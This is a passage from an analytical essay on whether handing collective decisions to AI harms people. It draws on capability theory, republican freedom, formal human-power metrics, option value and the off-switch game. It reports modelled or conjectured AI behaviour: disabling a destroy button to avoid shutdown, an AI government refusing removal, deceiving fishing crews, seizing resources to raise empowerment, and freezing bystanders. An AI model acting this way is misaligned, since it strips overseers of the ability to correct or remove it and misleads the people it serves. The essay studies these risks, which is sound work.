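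On a third view, active citizenship is practice for running one's own life. The Cosmos Institute draws on Alexis de Tocqueville's account of early American townships, where people who took part in local affairs became more energetic and capable. The Institute presents such participation as a defence against what he called "soft despotism", a gentle kind of submission. If this is right, people who lose their collective share may gradually lose personal autonomy too, and the 256 personal goals would not last. But this is a prediction about the effects of the loss, so it doesn't make a collective share part of welfare.

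The distinction can reverse the result of the weighted sum. Suppose autonomy's weight of 0.3 is split equally between collective self-government and personal autonomy. Let personal autonomy score 6 today, 7 with control kept and 8 after the handover, to reflect the growing number of personal goals. Today then scores 5.85, control kept 6.70 and the handover 6.80. The handover now comes first, though it came last when collective self-government had the whole 0.3, and autonomy's total weight hasn't changed. A list that includes autonomy without specifying which kind is therefore not enough to determine whether the handover is a harm.

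### Control over other people

A share of collective control includes some control over other people, which may not be good. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, argues that the value of control depends on who is controlling whom or what. Self-control is plausibly good in itself, as the Stoics thought. Control over a tool is usually good as a means. But control over another adult is typically bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case.

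Nyholm applies this to AI. People may use an AI system as an extension of their own agency, much as a hospital might use one to pursue its aims. Keeping control of the system is then a form of self-control, and losing control of it is a bit like getting drunk and losing control of one's car. But if an AI system were a person, people would face a dilemma, because giving up control of it might be dangerous and keeping control would mean controlling another person.

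Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons. His main worry is that complete control over a robot that looks and acts human would *symbolise* control over people, and he recommends not building such robots without a strong reason. This symbolic objection hardly applies to the handover, since AI systems that run a power grid or a tax office need not look human. The dilemma would still apply if those systems were persons.

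Even then, people can keep collective decisions for themselves without completely controlling AI systems. A country that doesn't let foreign governments vote in its elections isn't controlling those governments. People could similarly refuse to let AI systems govern them while leaving the systems free in other respects. This would be harder to defend if the systems lived under the same laws and had no say in them.

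Nyholm's distinction also matters for control among humans. A majority that bans a minority's religion controls other people, not just itself. If AI systems took over and protected the minority, the majority would have less say in decisions, but part of what it lost would be a power it should never have had.

Losing such a power could make the majority worse off, because something can be wrong to have and still benefit the person who has it. Slave-owners lost a great deal of control when slavery ended, and a welfare measure that counted every kind of control would record emancipation as a harm to them. A list can avoid this by counting only control over one's own life and an equal share of control over common affairs. The alternative is to accept that the owners were harmed but hold that this was no reason to keep slavery.

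But Nyholm's argument gives little support to the handover as a whole. Giving collective decisions to AI systems doesn't end control over people, because the systems then have that control. Nyholm allows that control over children can be good, but this doesn't extend to adults just because a system is much more intelligent than they are. He objects to controlling a "fully mature moral agent", and adults would still be mature moral agents.

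## Capability measures and dependence on another's goodwill

Capability measures also begin with a list of things that matter in a life, but they record what people are able to do or be, whether or not they do it or enjoy it. The things on the list, which Sen calls functionings, include being well nourished, moving about and taking part in the life of the community. A person's capability set contains every combination of functionings they could achieve, so it shows which lives are open to them.

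Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, imagines two people with identical bicycles, one of whom is disabled and can't ride. A measure of the goods they own would miss the large difference in their ability to get about. A measure of happiness or satisfied desires may miss it too, if the disabled person has adapted to the disability.

Sen also criticises how standard economic theory values choice. Under that theory, a consumer who loses every option except the one she was going to pick is as well off as before. In the invented example, the collective arrangements within people's reach fall from 16 to 1. If the remaining arrangement is everyone's favourite, there is no loss under standard theory, but there is one under a measure that values having the choice.

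The number of options is only a rough guide, though. In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) treats writing to a newspaper by letter and by email as two options only if the difference matters to the writer or counts by convention. Similarly, the 16 arrangements are 16 options only if they differ in ways that matter.

Researchers can rarely observe the lives people could have led, so they often rely on what people achieve. In 1984, South Africa's income per head was about seven times that of Sri Lanka or China, yet its life expectancy was 54 years, compared with 70 in Sri Lanka and 69 in China. Sen treats such figures as evidence of people's freedom to live long, because nearly everyone who can live longer does. Researchers can't infer political influence from achievements in the same way, because a country can have good hospitals whether its people chose the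 government that runs them or could never have had another.

### Well-being freedom and agency freedom

Sen's 1984 Dewey Lectures, published in 1985, dealt with the relation between well-being, agency and freedom. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) distinguishes two kinds of freedom. Well-being freedom is the freedom to advance one's own well-being. Agency freedom is the freedom to advance whatever goals and values one has reason to advance, including goals unrelated to one's own well-being.

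A person's agency freedom and well-being can move in opposite directions. When the British authorities in India released Gandhi from restrictions on his political activity, his agency freedom grew. He used it to campaign and fast for independence, which somewhat reduced his own well-being. Sen also describes a man who cares more about building a monument to his hero than about avoiding hunger. The state may still have better reason to help him eat than to help him build the monument.

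After the handover, people have more well-being freedom than they do today, provided that the 256 personal goals include the important ones. Their agency freedom is harder to assess. A woman whose main aim is to reform the constitution is no longer free to pursue that aim with any prospect of success. The AI systems might adopt her reform for their own reasons, but she would then get the result she wanted without having been free to bring it about.

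Sen says that more agency freedom is an advantage to a person but doesn't necessarily improve their well-being. A capability measure can therefore count disenfranchisement as a loss without counting it as a loss of welfare. Concluding from the reformer's case that the handover harmed her requires either a broader idea of harm than most welfare measures use or a further argument that her life goes worse when she can't pursue her aims.

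### Whether the list includes political control

Sen has never fixed a complete list of capabilities, but the philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten, including control over one's environment. Its political part covers participating effectively in political choices, along with free speech and association. Its material part covers holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum wants everyone to reach a threshold in each capability. In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash explains that the threshold applies to what Nussbaum calls combined capabilities, which require both developed personal abilities and suitable external conditions. A skilled campaigner keeps her abilities after the handover but lacks the conditions for using them. If later generations never learn how to run a government, they lose the abilities too, and restoring elections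 alone would not restore the capability.

The handover leaves people with no share in collective decisions, so it falls below any reasonable threshold for taking an effective part in politics. An official applying the list could easily miss this by checking only whether citizens have the legal right to vote. In the gradual scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people still vote, but their votes change little. The material part has the same weakness, because people may keep an equal right to seek work even when no employer has any reason to hire them.

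Many capability measures have no item about politics. For example, health economists use the ICECAP-A questionnaire to compare the effects of treatments and care services on adults. Its five questions cover feeling settled and secure; love, friendship and support; being independent; achievement and progress; and enjoyment and pleasure. For each question, respondents choose one of four statements that range from full capability to none.

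Somebody who has lost the ability to build a good life would score badly on several ICECAP-A questions, but disenfranchisement need not affect any of the answers. The independence question is the most closely related, but a healthy woman who manages her own affairs would probably say she is completely independent, whoever governs her country. She could get a perfect score in the handover by choosing the top statement for every question. Her answer to the security question might reflect some unease about the AI systems' power, but only if she felt it, because ICECAP-A relies on self-reports.

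That is not a flaw in a tool for comparing hip operations, but it would be one if a government used the questionnaire to judge whether AI had left its citizens' capabilities intact.

### Getting one's way without holding the levers

Even a list that includes political control does not specify what counts as having it. Most people who walk home safely at night do nothing to prevent muggings, because the police do it for them. Sen argued in the early 1980s that this protection can still serve their liberty, since they do not want to be mugged. In his view, liberty often depends on whether a person's preferences are effective, which they can be even if somebody else makes the decisions.

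Sen describes an unconscious accident victim who is known to reject medicines derived from cruel experiments on animals. A doctor who withholds such a medicine for that reason respects the patient's freedom, even if she thinks the medicine would do him good. Likewise, a health authority can eliminate an epidemic because residents want it gone, or because officials think this would improve residents' welfare. Sen considers both good reasons, but the residents' preferences guide the decision only in the first case.

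If the AI systems in the example set up whichever of the 16 collective arrangements people would choose, without holding a vote, people's share in making decisions would still be 0. But all 16 arrangements would be within their reach, because the systems would set up a different one if people's preferences changed accordingly. On Sen's account, people would keep their effective power.

In the original example, the systems maintain the same arrangement whatever people want, so people who like it are lucky. Sen compares this to a believer whose religion happens to be the one the state enforces. The believer's preferences have no effect on policy, but Sen thinks being able to live as one prefers still provides some important freedom, especially compared with a heretic who faces the Inquisition.

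Satisfaction surveys can't distinguish these two versions of the handover. Distinguishing them requires knowing what the systems would do if people wanted something else, and decades of popular government provide little evidence of that if people's wants never changed. Better evidence would come from places where opinion changed, particularly where the systems had predicted that the change would make people worse off. If policy followed opinion even then, the systems were probably acting on people's preferences and not only on a view about their welfare.

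Sen also says that people need an adequate opportunity to reason about what they want. AI systems that shaped people's wants and then fulfilled them would not give people effective power in this sense, no matter how closely policy matched their opinions.

### The generous potentate

In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) agrees with Sen that people can be free without making every choice themselves. But he thinks freedom requires more than getting what one wants. A person's preference must be decisive, meaning that she gets the result *because* she prefers it. He sets two conditions for a preference to be decisive.

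First, she must be able to get whichever option she might prefer, not only the one she does prefer. Otherwise, a prisoner could make himself free by learning to prefer prison. Sen accepts this condition.

Pettit's second condition is that the person must not depend on someone else's favour. He argues similarly that if favour were enough, someone whose master constantly interfered with her could free herself by learning to flatter him. She would get her way more often, but Pettit thinks it absurd to call her free, since the master could change his mind at any time.

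Pettit illustrates the condition with an oil-rich potentate who decides on a whim to spend his income on his poor subjects. The potentate brings in excellent teachers, subsidises helicopters for public transport and flies seriously ill people to the best hospitals abroad. Nobody has to use any of it. The subjects flourish, and we can suppose he will probably stay generous. Pettit agrees that they are much better off than before. But he says they have only good prospects of functioning well, not the capability, because these benefits depend on the goodwill of someone who is not bound to continue providing them.

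In a variation, the subjects can secure or improve their prospects by humouring the potentate and his favourites. Most readers will find this more disturbing than the original story. But the subjects now have to spend their lives fawning, and many welfare measures would count that as a harm. To show that dependence itself reduces capability, Pettit needs the original story, in which nobody has to flatter anyone.

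Citizens of a democracy depend on their government too, and most of them take little part in it. Pettit thinks they can still have some control, because several things force a government to respect their preferences. It may fear their reaction, activists may press their case, and rulers may be subject to their own laws, so that they suffer if the laws are bad. Pettit calls people's control over an outcome virtual if they accept an arrangement because it serves their preferences and would revise it if it stopped doing so.

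An AI government might be free of all these pressures. It would have no need to fear people who couldn't replace it, and it could ignore their campaigners. A bad tax or a dangerous road wouldn't harm it. If people could replace it, the first pressure would return, and they could leave nearly all the daily work of government to AI without losing virtual control. Pettit's standard may therefore allow people to hand over many decisions, but only if they keep the power to take them back.

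### Sen's answer

Pettit offers his second condition as a friendly extension of Sen's theory. Sen takes it as a serious objection and replies with three versions of the life of a disabled woman, which Qizilbash reports. The two accounts classify them differently:

| Her situation | Capability to go out | Freedom in Pettit's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps her | No | No |
| Volunteers always help her | Yes | No |
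| Well-paid servants must obey her | Yes | Yes |

Sen accepts that the difference between the volunteers and the servants matters, and that Pettit's idea of freedom captures it. He objects that this idea alone doesn't distinguish a woman who can't leave her house from one who goes out whenever she likes with volunteers' help. He wants to keep capability as a separate measure because it does distinguish them. On that view, people who live under reliably helpful AI systems have capability similar to that of the woman with volunteers, and their dependence should be recorded separately.

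Qizilbash thinks a capability measure can also distinguish between relying on volunteers and having servants if it covers more than the ability to move about. If the woman's self-respect requires her not to depend on volunteers, she lacks the capability for self-respect when volunteers help her and has it when servants do. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes the social bases of self-respect, so a measure based on it could count this loss.

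This works only when dependence threatens self-respect. Most people feel no shame at relying on a surgeon, and people born after the handover may feel none at relying on AI. A measure could count them as lacking the proper basis for self-respect even though they feel no shame, but its designers would then have to decide which kinds of dependence are degrading, and Pettit and Sen disagree about this sort of case.

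Nussbaum regards depending on others as a normal part of life, especially in childhood, illness and old age. But she warns that people who talk about a disabled person's need for care can overlook the fact that better-designed public spaces would let that person manage alone. Similarly, if only AI systems can operate a country's institutions, that may be because somebody built the institutions that way.

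### A friendly superintelligence

Like Bales, Pettit counts power as domination whether or not its holder uses it. In his theory, the holder dominates people if it could interfere in their choices without their being able to control the interference, however kindly it is meant. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this theory to superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. He argues that a friendly superintelligence could interfere in this way and would therefore dominate people. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) reconstructs Sparrow's argument and replies to it.

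Sparrow argues that people would be unfree under a superintelligence even if it consulted them before acting, as a good government does. His reason is that citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but probably couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which free citizens pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He thinks people would fail it with a superintelligence because they could never meet it as equals. So he thinks that people kept as well-treated pets, as Minsky imagined, would be unfree under even the kindest owner.

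The hardest case for this argument is an AI system guaranteed never to want to harm people. Sparrow says such a system would still dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. To preserve our freedom, it would have to be *unable* to act against our interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a system, and he questions whether something that can't form certain desires would be a genuinely intelligent agent.

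The doubt about agency is weak because, as Luck points out, most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents. The remaining claim is that the system could harm people if it wanted to, and how much this matters depends on what the guarantee covers.

If the system will never want to act against people's interests *as it understands them*, people may still be unable to get what they choose. If they voted for an arrangement that it thought worse for them, it would refuse. Their preferences would not be decisive, so Pettit's complaint would stand. By contrast, people have a kind of virtual control over a system that will never want to act against their decisions, including a decision to replace it. They don't need to humour it or fear that it will change its mind. Sparrow could still call this domination, but the relationship would have little of what made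 the potentate's rule objectionable. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a system will be either kind, and people who relied on a false guarantee would be as exposed as the potentate's subjects.

Luck also questions whether we should want complete freedom from domination. He imagines that humanity grows decadent and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI system that can never act against human interests lets this happen, while one that can act against them intervenes. Luck judges the second future better and concludes that we should want only as much freedom as is compatible with interference for the right reasons. He compares the AI system's power to that of parents over children, though he accepts that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not.

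But a cost can be worth paying, so the case does not show that domination costs people nothing.

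## Formulas for human power

Sen's theory describes what a capability set contains, but it has no single formula for how much freedom the set gives a person. An AI system meant to protect people's power needs such a formula to calculate which of its actions would leave them with more power. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several power metrics, which measure how many goals a person or group could reach.

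### Counting options

The simplest metric counts the options someone has. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) prove that this is the only way to rank sets of options that satisfies three plausible axioms. The axioms are that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, that two options offer more freedom than either alone, and that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank. Suppose one commuter can only take the train and another can only take the bus. By the first axiom they are equally free, and by the third they are still equally free if both get a bicycle. Extending this argument to larger sets shows that only the number of options matters.

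Critics object that counting options gives trivial and terrible ones as much weight as good ones. A commuter with ten identical buses would be freer than one with a bus, a train and a bicycle, and a choice between three prisons would offer as much freedom as a choice between three universities. Potoms and Lauwers mention other ways of ranking sets, such as by their best options or by how different the options are. But ranking by best options ignores the loss of alternatives, as standard economic theory does, and ranking by diversity requires someone to judge how different two constitutions are.

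### Influence measured in bits

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a metric based on what an agent's actions change. They treat an action as a message sent and the agent's later sensor reading as the message received. Empowerment is the channel capacity between the two, which is the most information the reading could carry about the action. It is measured in bits, where one bit distinguishes two possibilities and each extra bit doubles the number.

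A light switch that always works gives a person 1 bit of empowerment. If it does the opposite of what they intend one time in ten, they have about 0.53 bits. If the light comes on at random, regardless of the switch, they have none. Two switches that control the same lamp in the same way give no more empowerment than one, so this metric doesn't count duplicate options.

Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as an agent's influence over what it perceives, which can overstate people's power in collective decisions. Voters in a sham election would see a different result announced if they voted differently, so the measure counts them as empowered even if the result has no further effect. Later versions of the metric often measure influence over the future state of the world instead.

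Even with that change, empowerment still counts influence over things nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with them. An assistant can let the switches work and block all the goals, or freeze the switches and let the person reach any goal. In the first case, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the second case, empowerment is about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore block every goal. An AI government could do something similar by giving citizens many settings to adjust in their homes and games while preventing them from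 changing anything they cared about.

The result also depends on whose empowerment a system maximises. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), artificial agents that maximised their own empowerment gathered resources, changed their surroundings and built a house in the game Crafter. An AI system with that aim would have a reason to take control from people.

### From possible goals to a single score

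Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead, drawing on the capability approach. They treat a goal as a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they want. The AI system considers a wide range of goals people might have, without trying to find out which ones they do have. The range must be wide enough that every possible state of the world satisfies at least one goal.

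For each goal, the system estimates the chance that the person would reach it if they pursued it, and gives a lower score the longer that would take. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps scores about 0.90. The axioms require the score to depend only on the probabilities of what might happen. It can be 0 only if the person can't reach the goal, and 1 only if they already have. Until they reach it, the score must depend only on the scores of the situations that might come next. Several formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

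They then combine the scores for all the goals into individual power:

individual power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of reaching the goal)^ζ

Most of this formula follows from the axioms. Power must rise with the chance of reaching each goal, all goals must count alike, and the effect of one goal must not depend on the others, which together lead to a sum. Adding a goal that the person can't reach must change nothing. Reducing all the chances by the same proportion must not change which of two situations gives more power, so the formula raises each chance to an exponent, ζ. Reliable success must count for more than uncertain success, so ζ must be above 1. If life has two unrelated parts, their scores must add up, which requires the logarithm. For example, someone who can choose any of 4 jobs (2 bits) in any of 8 towns (3 bits) has 32 combinations (5 bits).

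Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2. A person who is sure to reach whichever of four goals they choose then has 2 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, so they have 0 bits.

To combine the power of different people, the system calculates:

aggregate power = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξ × individual power)

Here ξ can be any number above 0, and higher values give more protection to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with 8 bits each have an aggregate power of 7. If one has 12 bits and the other 4, their average is still 8, but the aggregate is about 4.0 because the weaker person's power almost entirely determines it.

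The axioms again require that everyone count alike and that the aggregate rise when any person's power rises. Adding an all-powerful person must leave it unchanged. Heitzig and Potham also need one of two stronger conditions. Either moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the aggregate, or some losses to one person must be impossible to make up with any gain to an equally powerful person. With ξ = 1, if someone loses their only bit of power, the choice between two sure goals, no gain to one other person who also has 1 bit can make up for it. With ξ = 4, even gains to 15 such people can't.

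The aggregate is 8 for one person with 8 bits but 7 for two such people, so it would rise if a death removed someone from the sum. Anyone using the formula would have to keep counting the dead as people without power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the approach faces problems about whom to count.

Long-term power combines the aggregates at all future times in a similar way:

long-term power = −log₂ of the expected value of (the sum, over future times, of γ^(steps ahead) × 2^(−η × aggregate power))^ρ

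A higher η penalises uneven power over time, and a higher ρ penalises uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham want the system to avoid unevenness and risk, though the axioms also allow formulas that ignore or favour them. With η = 1 and no discounting, two periods at 4 bits score 3, while one at 8 and one at 0 score about 0. But the discount factor γ must be below 1, so later losses count for less. If γ is 0.97 a year, a year without power a century from now counts about 5 per cent as much as one today.

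### One person's power and humanity's power

In the invented example, if people are certain to reach any listed goal they pursue and we ignore delay, each person's 64, 128 and 256 personal goals come to 6, 7 and 8 bits, so the handover looks best. If we instead treat humanity as a single agent choosing among collective arrangements, the handover is a total loss, because the number of arrangements falls from 16 to 1, or from 4 bits to 0.

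The choice of agent matters so much because one person among millions has almost no influence over civilisation to lose. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, each person's power can even rise when people collectively lose control. Suppose that other people's votes settle which of the 16 arrangements society adopts, and that the AI system's model gives all 16 the same probability whatever one citizen does. Her chance of getting whichever arrangement she wants is 1/16. With ζ = 2, the sum is 16 × 1/256 = 1/16, so her power is −4 bits. After the handover, one arrangement is certain and the other 15 are impossible, so the sum is 1 and her power is 0 bits.

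| Power, in bits | Today | Control kept | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person, over personal goals | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Each person, over collective arrangements | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Humanity as one agent, over collective arrangements | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The citizen influences nothing in either case. Her score rises only because the formula gives a higher value to one certain result than to sixteen unpredictable ones. That weighting makes sense when a person is choosing between reliable and unreliable tools, but here the unpredictability comes from other people having a say.

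In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest calculating the collective power of groups and including it in the aggregate, but this is of limited help. Suppose we add humanity to the sum as one extra agent and score each person by their personal goals. With ξ = 1, keeping control scores higher than the handover only if there are fewer than 240 people. In a larger population, the gain of 1 bit for each person outweighs humanity's loss of all 4 of its bits. With ξ = 5, keeping control scores higher in any population below about 35 billion. Whether the handover counts as a harm to the eight billion people alive now could therefore depend on the value of ξ, which the axioms leave open. Including towns, unions and other groups would change the result again, depending on how much collective power each of them had to lose.

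Heitzig and Potham also describe a rule that permits an AI system's action only if it is not expected to lower aggregate power in the long run. The rule effectively uses today as the baseline. It would permit the handover if applied to individuals' personal goals, but forbid it if applied to humanity's power over collective arrangements.

### What a power-maximising AI might do

Heitzig and Potham derive some of the likely behaviour of such a system from small mathematical models and offer the rest as conjecture. In their design, the system chooses actions with higher scores more often but does not maximise long-term power outright, because the metric will almost certainly omit something important.

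They expect the system to offer people a manageable number of options, since people choose badly from very long menus. It would sometimes ask for confirmation. In one model, a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1 per cent. Asking once more before acting raises their discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96, while asking twice more lowers it slightly. The system would also make binding commitments so that people could plan around its actions.

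Its behavior around shutdown is less reassuring. In a model with a pause button and a destroy button, the system usually leaves the pause button working, unless people are likely to press it often or rely heavily on the system's help. But for most parameter values it disables the destroy button, because destroying the system would permanently deprive people of that help. An AI government built this way could refuse to let people remove it because it served their personal goals so well. This would fail Pettit's test, under which people can hand over many decisions only if they can take them back.

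A system that maximised satisfaction scores would have less reason to leave choices to people than one that maximised human power. If it could predict which meal someone would enjoy most, it could serve that meal without asking. If it learned from approval ratings like those Sharma and colleagues studied, it could gradually come to decide more for people. In the example, both systems would choose the handover if the power metric covered only personal goals. They would choose differently if AI systems also began choosing people's jobs and homes, because life satisfaction might stay at 8 while individual power fell.

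The power metric also gives a system no reason to make people easier to please. If the weight people put on having a say fell from 0.3 to 0.05, their power would not change, because the formula counts goals they might have. However, Heitzig and Potham think the system might deceive people about one another when accurate beliefs would leave them with less power. For example, it might tell each fishing crew that the others are respecting a catch limit, to keep the fishery from collapsing.

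The metric also does not by itself discourage people from depending on the system. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it may break down or turn against people, so that it values their ability to manage without it. The metric does not measure how people feel, so a population could score high on it and still be miserable.

### Power for people who would misuse it

Because all goals count equally, the ability to build a bomb adds as much to a person's power as the ability to build a boat. Heitzig and Potham still expect the system to withhold dangerous means if it predicts that someone will use them to harm others, because the victims' loss of power also counts.

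The aggregate gives victims considerable weight. Suppose a warlord and a villager both have 8 bits, and a weapon would raise the warlord to 12 while his attack would lower the villager to 4. With ξ = 1, the villager's loss adds 16 times as much to the sum as the warlord's gain removes, so the aggregate falls sharply. But with η and ρ also set to 1, a system that considered only these two people and this one period would hand over the weapon if it put the chance of an attack below 1 in 16. More potential victims would lower the acceptable risk. The formula counts an attack only through its effect on people's power and adds no separate penalty for wrongdoing.

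### Relying on a model of people

Every chance in the metric comes from the AI system's model of what people would do if they had a particular goal. If the model overestimates what people can do, the metric will overstate their power. For humanity as a whole, the model also has to predict how well people cooperate. Humanity has 4 bits of power today if the model assumes that people could organise to adopt any of the 16 arrangements, but little power to lose if it assumes that they never could.

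Heitzig and Potham warn that a system might settle on a convenient but inaccurate model or set of goals. It could also exploit the way someone lists the goals. If painting a fence in 1,000 colours counts as 1,000 goals, a paint shop could make up for the loss of many important opportunities. The same objection has long been made to counting options, and it applies here because the axioms require all goals to count alike.

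Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, propose a check that uses records of what happened to compare how often people get the result they are pursuing with how often they would get it by chance. Suppose researchers know which of the 16 arrangements people wanted on many occasions, and people wanted each one equally often. If people always got the arrangement they wanted, the check would give 4 bits. If AI systems maintained the same arrangement throughout, people would get what they wanted one time in 16, the rate expected by chance, and the check would give 0. The check wouldn't work if people had always wanted the same arrangement, because getting it every time would then be no evidence of influence.

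The check gives a lower limit on how much an observer could learn from events about what people were trying to do, not on how often they succeed. In one example from the paper, a person reaches whichever of two goals they choose 90 per cent of the time. If an interface swaps the two results, they never reach the goal they choose, but an observer can learn just as much about which one they chose. Researchers must therefore also test whether people succeed more or less often than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the check only for monitoring, because a system rewarded for its own score would have a reason to corrupt the measurement.

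### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI system may also work for one person among many. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards goals, and the assistant can move boxes into or out of their way. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

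The bystander lost empowerment in the following shares of 100 random layouts for each type of assistant:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Most of these figures are weaker evidence than they look. Yang and colleagues count any fall in the bystander's empowerment as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant that affected the bystander haphazardly might cause a fall in about half the layouts. The 96 per cent figure is much harder to explain that way. Yang and colleagues suggest that assistants pursuing the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment had less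 reason to do this, because their calculations allowed for a bystander who moved at random.

In layouts with especially large losses, they found several ways an assistant could disempower someone without aiming to. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did nothing for the user.

Yang and colleagues also tried training assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment, and it made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate would protect a weak bystander more strongly than a plain sum does, so it could reduce the user's success even further.

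Companies and government agencies that pay for an assistant may not accept that tradeoff. If each has an assistant that serves only its owner, most people will be bystanders to most of these assistants. Every owner could then correctly report that its assistant had made it more powerful, but none of these reports would include what the bystanders had lost.

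## Control as insurance against later losses

Someone who thinks that only feelings matter has no reason to value control for itself, but may still want people to keep it, because people who can change how their society runs can stop something that is making them miserable. This advantage has been missing from the invented example so far because life satisfaction there is assumed to stay at 8 after the handover. If satisfaction could fall, control would work like fire insurance, which costs something every year and pays out only if there is a fire.

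### What waiting is worth

Economists first worked out the value of being able to decide later when they were studying land and roads. Henry (1974) considered a ring road through the public forests around Paris. His *Investment decisions under uncertainty* and Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) reached much the same result, that planners who replace an uncertain future benefit with its average value will make too many irreversible decisions.

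The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains this with a forest that people can keep or clear for farming. Keeping it may turn out to be worth 320 or 60, depending on what it contains. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. To complete the example, suppose the high and low values are equally likely and clearing the forest at once is worth 200.

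Keeping the forest for ever is then worth 190 on average, so a planner who must decide today will clear it. A planner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't, which is worth (320 + 140) / 2 = 230 on average. This is 30 more than the best decision available today. The difference is the option value of waiting, which is the expected gain from being able to decide later, when more is known.

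The gain doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that it arises because someone who learns the facts and then picks the better option does at least as well on average as someone who picked in advance. Fisher adds that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have ignored this. Waiting can still be a mistake, because it means giving up the benefits of acting now. If clearing the forest at once were worth 250, the planner should clear it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the case for caution can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

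Waiting gains nothing if nobody will ever find out what the forest is worth. And, as Fisher points out, that information is valuable only to someone who can still act on it. After the handover, citizens might receive excellent reports on how their society is doing but be unable to use them to change its course.

*Metis AI* (2026) argues that AI systems designed to maximise expected value will tend to neglect option value. This is a fair criticism of a system that treats each decision as final. But a planner that waits in order to keep its options open is also maximising expected value, and it chooses better because it takes later decisions into account.

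It is unclear how much option value matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. But in a survey of 158 people about a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75 per cent of what they would pay for cleaner water.

### The value of a veto

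Suppose an AI system proposes a plan that brings a gain of 10 with probability 0.8 and a loss of 30 with probability 0.2. Its expected value is 8 − 6 = 2. If someone can examine the plan first and always stops it when it would bring the loss, the expected value rises to 8.

People make mistakes, though. If the person holding the veto errs with probability e, they wrongly stop a good plan that often and wrongly approve a bad one equally often:

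value with the veto = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e

With an error rate (e) of 10 per cent, the value is 6.6. Once e exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent, the value falls below 2 and the veto does more harm than good. Deciding by coin toss, which has an error rate of 50 per cent, gives a value of 1.

The kind of mistake matters too. A person who approves everything leaves the value at 2, so an unused veto does no damage but gives no protection. A person who rejects every bad plan does harm only if they also reject more than three-quarters of the good ones.

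As the plans improve, a veto holder has to be more accurate to be useful. If 95 per cent of plans are good, the expected value without a veto is 8, and a veto holder who errs more than about 14 per cent of the time lowers it. The case for a human veto can therefore weaken even if people judge plans just as well as before.

### Why an AI system might leave people a veto

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this reasoning to an AI system's own incentives. They imagine a robot designed to do what is best for a person, without knowing exactly what that is. It can disable its off switch and act, propose the action and wait for the person's response, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. They define its incentive to wait as:

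incentive = expected value of (chance that the person allows the action × its utility) − max(expected utility of the action, 0)

For the plan above, this comes to (8 − 14e) − 2 = 6 − 14e. If the person always judges correctly, the incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Being switched off is then evidence that the action was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the theorem that information never has negative expected value. The same theorem underlies option value.

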